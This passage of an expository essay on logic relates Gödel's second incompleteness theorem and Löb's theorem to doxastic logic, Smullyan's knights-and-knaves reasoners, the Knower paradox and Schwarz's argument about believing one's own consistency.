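1. ¬□⊥ (D)
2. □⊥ → ⊥ (line 1 rewritten)
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) (line 2, by necessitation)
4. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ (Löb's axiom, with ⊥ for A)
5. □⊥ (lines 3 and 4)

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other. This is the second incompleteness theorem in modal form. ¬□⊥ is still true of PA if PA is consistent. But necessitation applies to every axiom of GL, so adopting ¬□⊥ as an axiom amounts to claiming that PA proves its own consistency.

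Negative introspection also conflicts with Löb's axiom. A consistent system does not prove ⊥. By axiom 5 it would prove that it does not prove ⊥, and by lines 2 to 5 it would then prove ⊥. GL with axiom 5 therefore implies that the system is inconsistent.

The same problem arises for sentences other than ⊥. According to GL, if a system proves that it does not prove some particular sentence, then it proves every sentence. This is because an inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proves there is something it does not prove has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Zoe can believe that she has no belief about the dog without believing everything, which would be impossible if her beliefs obeyed GL.

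### Why the models differ

A GL model must satisfy two conditions. Any world accessible in two steps must be accessible in one, and there must be no infinite chain of worlds in which each is accessible from the one before. No world can be accessible from itself, since repeating it would give an infinite chain. If we keep moving to accessible worlds, we must eventually reach an end-point, a world from which no world is accessible. □A is true at an end-point for every A, including ⊥, because there are no accessible worlds in which A could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* uses end-points to explain why a system proves everything if it proves that it cannot prove some sentence. A sentence stating that the system proves this can be true only at an end-point, where every sentence that begins with a box is true.

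A model with two worlds, a and b, is enough to represent the second theorem. Let b be accessible from a, and let nothing be accessible from b.

- At b, □⊥ is true, because b is an end-point.
- At a, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at b. So ¬□⊥ is true at a.
- At a, □¬□⊥ is also false, because ¬□⊥ is false at b.

World a thus represents a consistent system that does not prove its own consistency. World b corresponds to the non-standard models described earlier, in which the arithmetical formula for "0 = 1 is provable" is true even though 0 = 1 is false. The system cannot rule out such a model, just as Zoe cannot rule out the dog.

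In a KD45 model, every world has access to at least one world, possibly itself, so a path from world to accessible world can always continue. In a GL model, every such path must eventually end. No model can meet both requirements, and this is the contradiction between D and Löb's axiom, expressed in terms of worlds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misguided to compare the strength of knowledge and provability or to combine them in one modal system. It says that the axiom T, □A → A, would be disastrous in GL, which proves □A → A only for sentences A it already proves. The same caution applies to belief. The form of the two logics alone does not show that a believer must be like PA, or that PA's predicament can be avoided because a believer avoids it.

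### The missing sentence

Necessitation, K and axiom 4 correspond to D1, D2 and D3, so KD45 satisfies all the derivability conditions. But it has no sentence that is equivalent to a statement about whether the agent believes that sentence. Its basic sentences stand for facts such as the presence of a hen, and it has no coding that would let a sentence refer to itself.

The language of GL has no such coding either, but Löb's axiom has the same effect. Given K and necessitation, it is equivalent to axiom 4 plus the existence of *fixed points*. A fixed point of "p is not provable" is a Gödel sentence. In GL this sentence is ¬□⊥, which states consistency, because GL proves ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

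Suppose, then, that a KD45 agent did believe an equivalence of this kind, p ↔ ¬Bp. Either the agent believes p or not.

- If the agent believes p, it follows by closure that the agent believes ¬Bp. By axiom 4 the agent also believes Bp. These two beliefs contradict each other, which D forbids.
- If the agent does not believe p, then by axiom 5 the agent believes ¬Bp. By closure, the agent therefore believes p, contrary to what we supposed.

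No KD45 agent can believe the equivalence p ↔ ¬Bp, but the equivalence can still be true. For example, let p be "there is no dog in the yard". In Zoe's actual world, p is true and she does not believe p. So p and ¬Bp are both true and the equivalence holds, even though Zoe could not believe it.

The same thing happens with a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in the 1940s. The sentence "it is raining but I do not believe it" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Hintikka's explanation, as Páez presents it, is that the speaker cannot believe the sentence. A speaker who did would believe that it is raining and also believe that they do not believe this. By axiom 4 they would also believe that they do believe it, which violates D. Páez's weaker axiom is enough to rule out this combination, so the explanation does not require Mary to have beliefs about all her beliefs. It is also enough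 for the first of the two cases above.

The result about p ↔ ¬Bp does not depend on the doubtful axiom 5. The agents of KD4, who lack that axiom, cannot believe the equivalence either. They still believe ¬B⊥, by D and necessitation, so if they also believed the equivalence, they could follow the proof of the second theorem, with B in place of □, to a contradiction. If we drop D as well, an agent can believe the equivalence and be consistent, as long as they do not believe that they are consistent. This is the situation Gödel described for formal systems.

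The axioms of belief therefore produce Gödel's result only if we add a self-referring sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that we should, because Hintikka meant his logic for human-like reasoners, who can say "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". Once the language includes such sentences, axiom 4 is enough to derive Löb's theorem for knowledge. Since axiom T gives "if I know p, then p" for every p, every p then becomes a theorem and the logic is inconsistent.

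This is a good reason not to treat Hintikka's logic as a complete account of what people can think. But only the enlarged logic is inconsistent, since the one-world model again shows that the original is consistent. A person can also say a self-referring sentence without believing the equivalence that the proof requires.

### Consistency as a modelling choice

Logicians assume D when they build their models, and they did not arrive at it by studying believers. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* notes that the literature typically takes belief to satisfy either K45 or KD45, which is K45 plus D. In K45 there can be worlds from which no world is accessible, and an agent in such a world believes ⊥.

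A person with contradictory beliefs would not refute any theorem of KD45. If the traveller believes both that Sydney is the capital and that it isn't, KD45 does not describe him. K45 allows his inconsistency but describes him badly, because closure implies that he believes everything. Reichgelt makes this point about inconsistent agents in general.

D is more plausible as a standard for beliefs than as a description of them. Hintikka thought it unfair to call someone "inconsistent", a word that ordinarily implies irrationality or dishonesty, when they know the axioms of a theory but have missed a remote consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred to call denying such a consequence "indefensible". One can likewise read D as the claim that nobody can defend believing both p and ¬p, which remains reasonable even if many people do believe both.

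The two-line proof that KD45 agents are consistent and believe they are consistent assumes their consistency in its first line, so it is not evidence that any actual person is consistent.

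## Smullyan's reasoners and belief in one's own consistency

An axiom of KD45 makes its agents consistent. Smullyan's reasoners have no such axiom, so we can ask what would make them inconsistent. Smullyan presented them in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986), at the first conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge. His 1987 book *Forever Undecided* uses puzzles about them to lead up to the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

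Most of the puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Suppose a native says q, and let k be the sentence "this native is a knight". Then k and q are either both true or both false, so a visitor who hears the statement and believes the rules of the island will believe k ↔ q.

This gives Smullyan a self-referring sentence without code numbers. Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A visitor who believes the rules then believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which has the same form as the equivalence for Gödel's sentence G.

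### The types of reasoner

What the remark does to the visitor depends on how well he reasons and on how much he knows about his own reasoning. *Forever Undecided* grades reasoners as follows, where each condition holds for all sentences p and q:

| Type | Definition |
|---|---|
| 1 | He believes every tautology, and if he believes p and p → q, he believes q |
| 1* | He is of type 1, and if he believes p → q, he also believes Bp → Bq |
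| 2 | He is of type 1, and he believes (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq |
| 3 | He is of type 2, and if he believes p, he also believes Bp |
| 4 | He is of type 3, and he believes Bp → BBp |

Suppose a type 1 reasoner believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that the capital lies on the coast. He will conclude that Sydney lies on the coast, but he may not know that he reasons this way. A type 2 reasoner does know. A type 3 reasoner also believes that he believes each thing he believes, and a type 4 reasoner knows that this is always true of him. Every type 3 reasoner is also type 1*, but a type 2 reasoner need not be.

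The list stops at type 4 because a type 4 reasoner already knows that he is of type 4, so a "type 5" defined by that knowledge would add nothing. Each type 4 reasoner can therefore prove about himself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic. Types 2, 3 and 4 add the derivability conditions D2, D1 and D3 respectively, with "believed" in place of "provable".

Smullyan has a further set of terms for how a reasoner's beliefs relate to the facts and to each other:

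- An *accurate* reasoner has no false beliefs.
- A *conceited* reasoner believes that he is accurate. For every p, he believes Bp → p.
- A *normal* reasoner believes that he believes p whenever he believes p. This is the condition that type 3 adds.
- A *stable* reasoner satisfies the converse: whenever he believes that he believes p, he really does believe p.
- A *peculiar* reasoner believes some p and also believes that he does not believe p.

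A peculiar reasoner has at least one false belief, because he believes p and also believes that he does not believe p. He need not be inconsistent, because p and "I do not believe p" can both be true. But if he is also normal, he is inconsistent, by the argument that explained Moore's puzzle. Smullyan doubts that a person could be peculiar, and Páez's replacement for axiom 4 rules out peculiar reasoners.

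### What happens on the island

A type 4 reasoner arrives on the island and believes its rules. He also believes that he is consistent and always will be. A native says to him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The reasoner then thinks as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, so I will believe that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also notice my new belief, so I will believe that I do believe he is a knight.
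3. These two beliefs contradict each other, so I will be inconsistent.
4. But I will never be inconsistent. Therefore I will never believe that he is a knight.
5. That is exactly what he said. He told the truth, so he is a knight.
6. Now I believe that he is a knight, and I notice that I believe it.
7. He said I never would. What he said is false, so he is not a knight.

The reasoner now believes both that the native is a knight and that he isn't. None of the steps is a logical error. The first three show only that the reasoner would be inconsistent if he believed the native was a knight, and he could have safely stopped there. In step 4 he relies on his own consistency, and every later step depends on that one.

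Step 4 also requires the reasoner to believe that he will remain consistent, because the native said "never" and Smullyan's Bp covers everything the reasoner will ever believe. A reasoner who believed only that he had been consistent so far could conclude that he had not yet believed the native to be a knight, but not that he never would.

If the rules really hold, whether the native is a knight depends on whether the reasoner stays consistent. If the reasoner believes in his own consistency, he becomes inconsistent and believes everything, including that the native is a knight. The native's remark was then false, so the native is a knave. If the reasoner stays consistent, steps 1 to 3 guarantee that he never believes the native is a knight, so the remark was true and the native is a knight. We can work this out from outside, but a consistent reasoner can't, because our argument uses his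 consistency as a premise. According to *Forever Undecided*, he does know that if he ever believes in his own consistency, he will become inconsistent.

Smullyan first considers a native who says, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight", where believing something correctly means believing it when it is true. A type 1 visitor can reason that if the native were a knave, the remark would be false, so the visitor would correctly believe a knave to be a knight, which is impossible. He therefore concludes that the native is a knight. If the rules hold, this reasoning is sound and his conclusion is correct. But then the remark was false, and a knight cannot have made it. So no native of an island where the rules hold could say this to a type 1 reasoner who believes them. A native could make the remark without "correctly", and its effect would depend on what the reasoner believes about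 himself.

### The proof in symbols

Any sentence p can replace k, the sentence from the knights-and-knaves puzzle, as long as the reasoner believes p ↔ ¬Bp. In another of Smullyan's examples, a theology professor tells a student, "God exists if and only if you will never believe that God exists", and the student believes the professor.

Each line below is something that the reasoner comes to believe:

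| | He believes | What this line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ↔ ¬Bp | His trust in the island's rules, or in the professor |
| 2 | p → ¬Bp | Line 1 and logic (type 1) |
| 3 | Bp → B¬Bp | Line 2 and the condition for type 1*, which every type 3 reasoner meets |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | His knowledge that he is normal (type 4) |
| 5 | (BBp and B¬Bp) → B⊥ | His knowledge that his beliefs are closed (types 2 and 3) |
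| 6 | Bp → B⊥ | Lines 3, 4 and 5 and logic (type 1) |
| 7 | ¬B⊥ | His belief in his own consistency |
| 8 | ¬Bp | Lines 6 and 7 and logic (type 1) |
| 9 | p | Lines 1 and 8 and logic (type 1) |
| 10 | Bp | Line 9 and the fact that he is normal (type 3) |
| 11 | ⊥ | Lines 8 and 10 and logic (type 1) |

The proof uses normality twice. Line 10 requires only that the reasoner is normal, whereas line 4 requires him to know that he is. A reasoner of type 3 is normal but may not know it, in which case this proof does not apply to him even if he believes he is consistent.

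### What self-confidence costs

Weaker reasoners also get into trouble if they believe p ↔ ¬Bp, but it takes a stronger form of self-confidence. *Forever Undecided* lists four results:

| Type of reasoner | What he believes about himself | What happens to him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is always accurate | He becomes peculiar, and so inaccurate |
| 1* | He will never be peculiar | He becomes peculiar |
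| 3 | He will never be peculiar | He becomes inconsistent |
| 4 | He will always be consistent | He becomes inconsistent |

The first result does not require the reasoner to have self-knowledge. A conceited reasoner believes Bp → p, and from the native's remark he also gets Bp → ¬p. Together these imply ¬Bp, which he now believes, and then by the equivalence he believes p. So he believes p and also believes that he doesn't believe p. The argument only needs him to be confident of his accuracy about p. If the island's rules really hold, p is also false, so he is wrong about p despite that confidence.

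A type 1* reasoner can see that believing p would make him peculiar, because he would then also believe ¬Bp. If he is sure he will never be peculiar, he concludes that he will never believe p. That conclusion is equivalent to p, so he believes p and becomes peculiar. Smullyan calls the result "a bit sad", since it seems perfectly reasonable to assume that one isn't peculiar.

The other two results follow quickly. A type 3 reasoner is normal, so if he is peculiar, he is inconsistent. A type 4 reasoner also knows this about himself. So if he believes he is consistent, he believes he is not peculiar, and the third result applies to him.

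The more a reasoner knows about his own thinking, therefore, the less confidence in himself it takes to lead him into error. A type 1 reasoner who believes he is always accurate makes an odd mistake about what he believes. A type 4 reasoner ends up believing everything if he merely believes that he will never contradict himself.

A reasoner who is not normal can avoid this. Smullyan's reasoner of type G* believes every theorem of the provability logic GL, read as a statement about himself. He also believes that he is accurate, and therefore that he is consistent. His beliefs are closed, and if he believes nothing beyond what this description requires, he is consistent. But he never believes that he believes he is consistent. He even believes that he does not believe he is consistent, because GL has the theorem ¬B⊥ → ¬B¬B⊥. This makes him peculiar. He stays consistent only because he never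 notices his belief in his own consistency, and he wrongly believes that if he had such a belief, he would notice it.

Another way for a reasoner to lose the option of believing in his own consistency requires no native or self-referring sentence. Smullyan says that a reasoner is "afraid" to believe something if he believes that believing it would make him inconsistent. Suppose that a normal reasoner of type 1 is afraid to believe in his own consistency, so that he believes B¬B⊥ → B⊥. If he then comes to believe ¬B⊥, he also believes B¬B⊥, because he is normal. He concludes B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥, so his fear is justified only because he has it.

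This result bears on the popular claim that nobody can consistently believe in their own consistency. If a reasoner of this kind accepts the claim about himself, it becomes true of him, even if it wasn't before. Smullyan notes that, in general, there is no reason why a type 4 reasoner should not believe in his own consistency.

### The self-fulfilling cure

Löb's theorem also has a version for belief. In *Forever Undecided*, a type 4 reasoner with rheumatism is thinking of visiting the island for its sulphur baths, and asks his doctor whether the cure works. The doctor replies that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor and takes the cure, but then starts to worry, because he has no evidence that the cure will work or that he will ever believe it will. A native says to him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure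 will work."

Let C be "the cure will work". The reasoner believes BC → C because of the doctor, and k ↔ (Bk → C) because of the native. He thinks:

1. Suppose I come to believe that the native is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is Bk → C.
2. I will also notice that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe Bk.
3. From these two beliefs I will conclude C. So if I believe he is a knight, I will believe that the cure will work.
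4. According to my doctor, the cure will then work.
5. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. This is what he said, so he is a knight.
6. Now I do believe that he is a knight. Therefore the cure will work.

The reasoner now believes C, and if the doctor was right, the cure will work. He reached this belief without learning anything about sulphur baths. He only has to believe the rules of the island, whether or not they hold.

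For any sentence q, a visitor could meet a native who makes the corresponding remark about q. The visitor would then believe p ↔ (Bp → q) for some sentence p. Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if he has such a p for every q. By the belief version of Löb's theorem, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 believes Bq → q only if he believes q. Smullyan calls a reasoner with this property *modest*, since he trusts his own judgement about q only when he already believes q.

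Suppose someone a modest reasoner trusts tells him, "If you believe you will win the lottery, you will win." The reasoner will then believe that he will win. An ordinary patient whose doctor says that a cure works for those who believe in it can stay undecided without being illogical. The doctor's claim produces belief only in a reasoner who also has the self-referring sentence.

As with formal systems, the result about consistency is the special case in which C is ⊥. The doctor's statement then amounts to "You are consistent," and the native's to "You will never believe that I am a knight." The same six steps lead the reasoner to believe ⊥.

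*Forever Undecided* shows that a modest reasoner who believes he is stable is either unstable or inconsistent, so he cannot safely trust even his beliefs about what he believes. Suppose a modest reasoner believes that he is stable, so for every p he believes BBp → Bp. In particular, he believes BB⊥ → B⊥. This has the form Bq → q, with B⊥ for q, so by modesty he believes B⊥, that is, that he is inconsistent. If he is in fact stable, he also believes ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent. Otherwise, he is unstable.

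### Undecided about one's own consistency

A type 4 reasoner who believes p ↔ ¬Bp cannot consistently believe that he is consistent. If he is also stable, he cannot consistently believe that he is inconsistent either, because a stable reasoner who believes that he believes ⊥ also believes ⊥.

A small model of possible worlds shows that this kind of indecision involves no contradiction. The earlier model with two worlds, a and b, is not quite enough. The believer at a is consistent and does not believe that he is, but he does believe that he is inconsistent, because B⊥ is true at b and b is the only world accessible to him. Three worlds in a chain solve this:

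**w → v → u**

The world u is also accessible from w, as the condition for axiom 4 requires. No world is accessible from u. Let p be "the native is a knight", which is true at w and v and false at u.

| World | Accessible worlds | p | Is he consistent there? | What he believes there about his consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | v and u | true | Yes | He is undecided |
| v | u | true | Yes | He believes that he is inconsistent |
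| u | none | false | No | He believes everything |

At u the reasoner believes ⊥, because u is an end-point. At v he does not, because ⊥ is false at u, which is accessible from v. So B⊥ is true at u and false at v. Both worlds are accessible from w, so at w he believes neither B⊥ nor ¬B⊥. He is also consistent at w, since ⊥ is false at v and u.

At w, the reasoner also believes the equivalence that follows from the native's remark, p ↔ ¬Bp, because it is true at both v and u. At v, p is true and he does not believe it. At u, p is false and he believes it, as he believes everything there. The native is a knight, but the reasoner does not know whether he is.

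At w, however, the reasoner is not stable. The sentence "I believe that the native is a knave" is true at v and at u, so at w he believes that he believes the native is a knave. But at w he doesn't believe the native is a knave, because the native is a knight at v. A consistent reasoner in any finite chain of this kind is unstable in a similar way.

Smullyan therefore uses a different example to show that a reasoner can be consistent, stable and undecided at once. This reasoner believes exactly the theorems of GL, taken as statements about his own beliefs. Smullyan checks that GL's axioms are true of this reasoner and that its rules preserve truth. Everything the reasoner believes is then true, so he is consistent and stable, but he can never believe that he is consistent.

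Much weaker assumptions are enough to leave a reasoner undecided about the native. In another of the puzzles, a native says about a man named Paul, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." We know only that Paul has no false beliefs. He may be a poor logician, and he may never have visited the island. If he believed that the native was a knight, the remark would be false and the native would be a knave, so Paul's belief would be false. Paul therefore never believes it, which makes the remark true and the native a knight. It follows that Paul never believes that the native is a knave either. The argument assumes only that Paul has no false beliefs about the native, so it is much easier to apply to real people than the result about consistency. But it proves much less, only that there is one question Paul will never settle.

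### Refusing to believe the rules

A reasoner can keep believing in his own consistency by rejecting the rules of the island. He believes k ↔ ¬Bk only because he believes those rules, and the definition of type 4 doesn't require him to. Smullyan advises a visitor who hears the native's remark to stop believing that the rules hold. Likewise, the student can refuse to believe his theology professor. Without the equivalence, the proof in symbols loses its first line, and a type 4 reasoner can be consistent and believe that he is, like the agents of KD45.

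By doubting the rules, the reasoner may fail to believe something true. Suppose the rules hold but he doubts them, stays consistent and never believes that the native is a knight. Then the native told the truth, and k ↔ ¬Bk is true. The reasoner has kept his confidence in himself by not believing this biconditional. That does not make his choice unreasonable, since he knows about the rules only from hearsay, and Smullyan remarks that a visitor who found himself in a contradiction would have rational grounds for doubting them.

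A reasoner can refuse to believe the equivalence p ↔ ¬Bp only when it comes from outside. A type 4 reasoner who believes that he is modest has to believe one instance of it, GL's equivalence ¬B⊥ ↔ ¬B¬B⊥, in which p is the statement that he is consistent. He believes this because of what he believes about his own reasoning, so he can't avoid it by doubting a native.

The equivalence G ↔ ¬□G is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so it can't be avoided there either. Avoiding it requires working in a different system.

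## Whether human belief meets the conditions of the proof

The proof applies to Smullyan's type 4 reasoner only once he believes a sentence of the form p ↔ ¬Bp, which he infers from what a native tells him on an island where every native either always tells the truth or always lies. For the result to apply to people, they need another source for such an equivalence. It could come from a sentence that refers to itself because of where it happens to be written, or from arithmetic.

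### Self-reference by accident

Suppose Anna walks into Room 12 and finds one sentence on the blackboard: "Anna will never believe the sentence on the blackboard in Room 12." Call it p. Anna can see that p refers to itself, so she believes the biconditional "p is true if and only if I never believe p." If she had found the same words in Room 11, they would have referred to a different sentence in Room 12, and there would have been no puzzle.

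Philosophers have mostly used such cases to study truth. Gaifman (1992) refers to a sentence by the line it is written on, and Saul Kripke refers to one by describing where copies of it are printed. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, repeats an example of Kripke's in which nobody intends self-reference. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Each statement is partly about the other, so each is indirectly about itself, even if neither man notices.

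Smullyan advised his visitor to doubt the rules of the island. Anna would instead have to doubt her eyes or the number on the door, which is a much less attractive option. So people can easily come to believe an equivalence of the form the proof requires.

For the rest of Smullyan's proof, Anna only has to draw the handful of conclusions it uses, not believe everything that follows from her beliefs. A patient person could do this in a few minutes. The difficult step is the one where the reasoner relies on his own lasting consistency. Anna can stop before it, at "if I ever believe p, I will contradict myself."

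If the blackboard said only "Anna does not believe this sentence at the moment", she would face a milder problem. The sentence is true when she first reads it, because she has no view yet. If she notices this and comes to believe it, it becomes false. *Languages with Self Reference II* gives a simpler example, in which someone with exactly two beliefs comes to believe that she has exactly two, and so has three. In both cases, coming to believe a truth makes it false, but this involves no contradiction.

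### Belief as an operator and as a predicate

In the doxastic logic described so far, B is an *operator*, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer sentence, as "not" does. One can also treat belief as a *predicate*, which attaches to the name of a sentence, as in "Anna believes the sentence on the blackboard". Grim (1993) draws this distinction in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*.

This difference determines whether self-reference is available without further assumptions. With an operator, ¬Bp contains p and is longer than p, so no sentence can be identical to the denial that one believes it. A predicate applies instead to a name of the sentence, which can be shorter than the sentence and can therefore occur inside it.

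If the language also contains arithmetic, the code number of a sentence A, written ⌜A⌝, serves as its name. The diagonal lemma applies to every predicate, including a new predicate B that does not appear in the axioms. So there is a sentence D for which Robinson arithmetic proves D ↔ ¬B⌜D⌝. Anyone whose beliefs include arithmetic and are closed under logical consequence believes this equivalence, even without a native's statement or a sentence on a blackboard.

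Logicians still have a good reason to want the predicate, because it can take a variable where an operator needs a sentence. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives the example "Bill knows everything Sue knows", which means that for every x, if Sue knows x, then Bill knows x. "I have at least one false belief", which most people believe, also needs a variable. However, some philosophers hold that people believe propositions and not sentences, which favours the operator.

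Generalizing in this way can produce unintended self-reference. Bolander imagines a robot that moves toy blocks and knows nothing about a new, striped block. We would like the robot to know the sentence "I know no sentence about the striped block." But if "about" covers every sentence that mentions the striped block, this sentence is itself about the striped block. If the robot knows it, then it is true, so the robot does not know it. Bolander avoids the contradiction by defining "about" differently.

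Using an operator does not by itself prevent contradiction either. *Languages with Self Reference II* shows that modal logics run into the same contradictions once their language can describe the result of substituting one expression for another. The usual operator logics are consistent partly because their languages are so limited in what they can express.

### The Knower

The best-known contradiction of this kind is the Knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. According to Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, they offered it as a purified form of the surprise examination, a puzzle in which a teacher tells pupils that they will have a test but will not know beforehand which day it is on.

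Let K be a predicate for what I know. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not know G":

1. G ↔ ¬K⌜G⌝ (diagonal lemma)
2. K⌜G⌝ → G (whatever I know is true)
3. K⌜G⌝ → ¬K⌜G⌝ (lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬K⌜G⌝ (line 3)
5. G (lines 1 and 4)

This is a proof of G from two premises that I seem to know. If following a proof from known premises gives knowledge of its conclusion, I now know G:

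6. K⌜G⌝

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Bolander points out that somebody else can know G, because G is only about what I know.

Up to line 5, the argument resembles Gödel's first theorem, except that it produces a true sentence I cannot know rather than one a system cannot prove. The contradiction arises because I also know line 2. A consistent formal system cannot prove the corresponding line for its own Gödel sentence, "if G is provable, then G", because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

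Schwarz calls the Knower one of the toughest paradoxes he knows, and notes how little it assumes. It doesn't require that anyone be able to list what I know, or that I know what I know. But a commenter on his essay argued in April 2026 that the paradox may have little to do with knowledge. If we replace "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue", the replacement also implies A, so the same five lines prove G, and also prove that it is not the case that G is true and the sky is blue. Since we have proved G, G seems to be true, so the sky is not blue. That conclusion is absurd, and the contradiction seems to come from truth, which is involved in knowledge only because knowing A implies that A is true.

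*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* supports this diagnosis by describing the Knower as a generalization of Alfred Tarski's theorem. That theorem rules out a predicate "true" that satisfies "A is true if and only if A" for every sentence A of its own language. Belief is therefore the more interesting case, because a belief can be false.

### Montague's and Thomason's theorems

Montague generalized the Knower paradox into a theorem in 1963, and Richmond Thomason proved a version for belief in 1980. The table lists the assumptions of both theorems, as Bolander states them, and those of a third theorem of Bolander's own. B stands for knowledge in Montague's theorem and for belief in the other two. Each of the three sets of assumptions is inconsistent.

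| Assumption, for all sentences A and C | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| B⌜A⌝ → A | yes | | |
| The agent believes B⌜A⌝ → A | yes | yes | |
| The agent believes whatever Robinson arithmetic proves | yes | yes | yes |
| Closure: if the agent believes A → C and A, the agent believes C | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent never believes both A and ¬A | | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | | yes | yes |
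| Negative introspection | | | yes |

Thomason's theorem has a short proof. The agent believes each of these sentences:

1. D ↔ ¬B⌜D⌝ (arithmetic)
2. B⌜D⌝ → D (the agent's trust in his own beliefs)
3. ¬B⌜D⌝ (lines 1 and 2)
4. D (lines 1 and 3)
5. B⌜D⌝ (line 4, by positive introspection)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Smullyan's conceited reasoner fell into contradiction in the same way, but through a native's statement instead of arithmetic. *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief* (Cross, 2001) summarizes Thomason's result as showing that an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe the truth of Robinson arithmetic.

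Line 2 is the weak point when the proof is applied to people. Someone who believes line 1 can see that if they ever believed D, D would be false. This gives them a strong reason to reject "if I believe D, then D is true", even if they trust themselves about everything else. The theorem thus rules out trusting one's own beliefs without exception, which few people, on reflection, would claim to do.

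Bolander's theorem does not assume any such trust. Its proof combines the earlier argument that no KD45 agent can believe p ↔ ¬Bp with the fact that, in a language with arithmetic, the agent must believe a sentence of this form. The KD45 axioms, which are consistent when B is an operator, are therefore inconsistent when B is a predicate in such a language. But this result depends on negative introspection, and there are other reasons to doubt that people have it.

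The phrase "arithmetic forces" also needs a qualification, because the equivalence follows from arithmetic but hardly anyone has ever had it in mind. The commenter on Schwarz's essay estimated that the Knower sentence would fill half a dozen to a dozen lines even in a convenient notation, and doubted that people can grasp what it states. Schwarz replied that some versions are just equations in whole numbers, and that the paradox returns for cleverer beings anyway. His reply is fair as a point about the concept of knowledge, but it leaves open whether any actual person has the belief that the proof requires.

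### Schwarz's argument about mathematical belief

Human belief is not closed, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. But Cross proves a result similar to Thomason's without assuming that belief is closed or ideal in any other way. Schwarz's argument of December 2025, sketched earlier, does not need closure either.

Let B⌜A⌝ mean that I believe the mathematical sentence A. Schwarz defines a second formula, BC⌜A⌝, which is true when there is a finite list of sentences that I believe and a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that they jointly imply A. I may never have noticed that they do. Assume that my beliefs are consistent with PA. The argument then checks the derivability conditions for BC:

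- **D1.** If PA proves A, then A follows from my beliefs, because the proof needs none of them.
- **D2.** If A → C follows from some of my beliefs and A from others, then C follows from the two lists together.
- **D3.** If A follows from my beliefs, then the sentence BC⌜A⌝ must follow from them as well.

D3 is the difficult condition, and Schwarz gives two ways to secure it. The first assumes that a computer could list my mathematical beliefs. "I believe A" then amounts to "the computer eventually lists A", and PA can prove any true statement of this kind by following the computation. The second assumes that I have positive introspection. If A follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, which I believe, then I also believe B⌜A₁⌝, …, B⌜Aₙ⌝. PA can prove that A follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, so BC⌜A⌝ follows from these further beliefs.

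Given the three conditions, the second incompleteness theorem applies. The formal statement that my beliefs are consistent with PA, ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝, does not follow from my beliefs, so I do not believe it.

The proof of the second theorem has to be carried out within my own beliefs, so D3 must follow from them. I must therefore have positive introspection and also believe the general principle that whenever I believe something, I believe that I believe it. Smullyan's type 4 reasoners differ from type 3 in believing this principle about themselves. Schwarz writes that the result holds "as long as I'm aware of what I believe", and this awareness has to include the principle.

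An example shows that the principle matters. Let c be the sentence ¬BC⌜0 = 1⌝, and consider someone who believes c, "I believe c", "I believe that I believe c" and so on, and no other mathematical sentence. This person has positive introspection. The beliefs are also consistent with PA, as we can see by building them up one at a time:

1. For someone with no beliefs at all, c is true, because PA alone does not prove 0 = 1. So c is consistent with PA.
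2. For someone who believes only c, c is therefore true, and so is "I believe c". So these two sentences are jointly consistent with PA.
3. For someone who believes only these two, both are true, and so is "I believe that I believe c". The same step can be repeated for ever.

Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of the beliefs, and no finite set of them is contradictory, so this believer is consistent. The believer also believes the formal statement of that consistency.

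A computer could list these beliefs too. In that case, the second theorem rules out a different sentence, in which the computer's program replaces the word "believe". A person might not recognize that program as a description of their own beliefs.

### The objection from "0 = 0"

The commenter's April 2026 objection, described near the start, is that the ordinary thought "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a different proposition from the formal sentence, so even someone who believes only that 0 = 0 can have that thought. Anything that follows in PA from this person's beliefs is a theorem of PA. The formal sentence therefore amounts to Con(PA), and it is no surprise that this person has no belief about that.

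One could close the gap by assuming that whoever believes the ordinary proposition also believes the formal sentence. The commenter found this assumption problematic and gave a separate reason to think that people never believe the formal sentence. A person has only finitely many arithmetical beliefs, so the obvious way to write "n is the code of one of my beliefs" in arithmetic is as a long list of the form "n is this number, or that number, and so on". But the code of a text is normally larger than any number the text contains. A sentence that contains the whole list therefore has a code larger than every number on the list, so it is not one of the listed beliefs. The commenter allowed that a more efficient coding might avoid this problem.

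If the argument works, it rules out any belief that spells out the whole list, even the belief that 0 = 0 is on it, so its conclusion is not specific to consistency.

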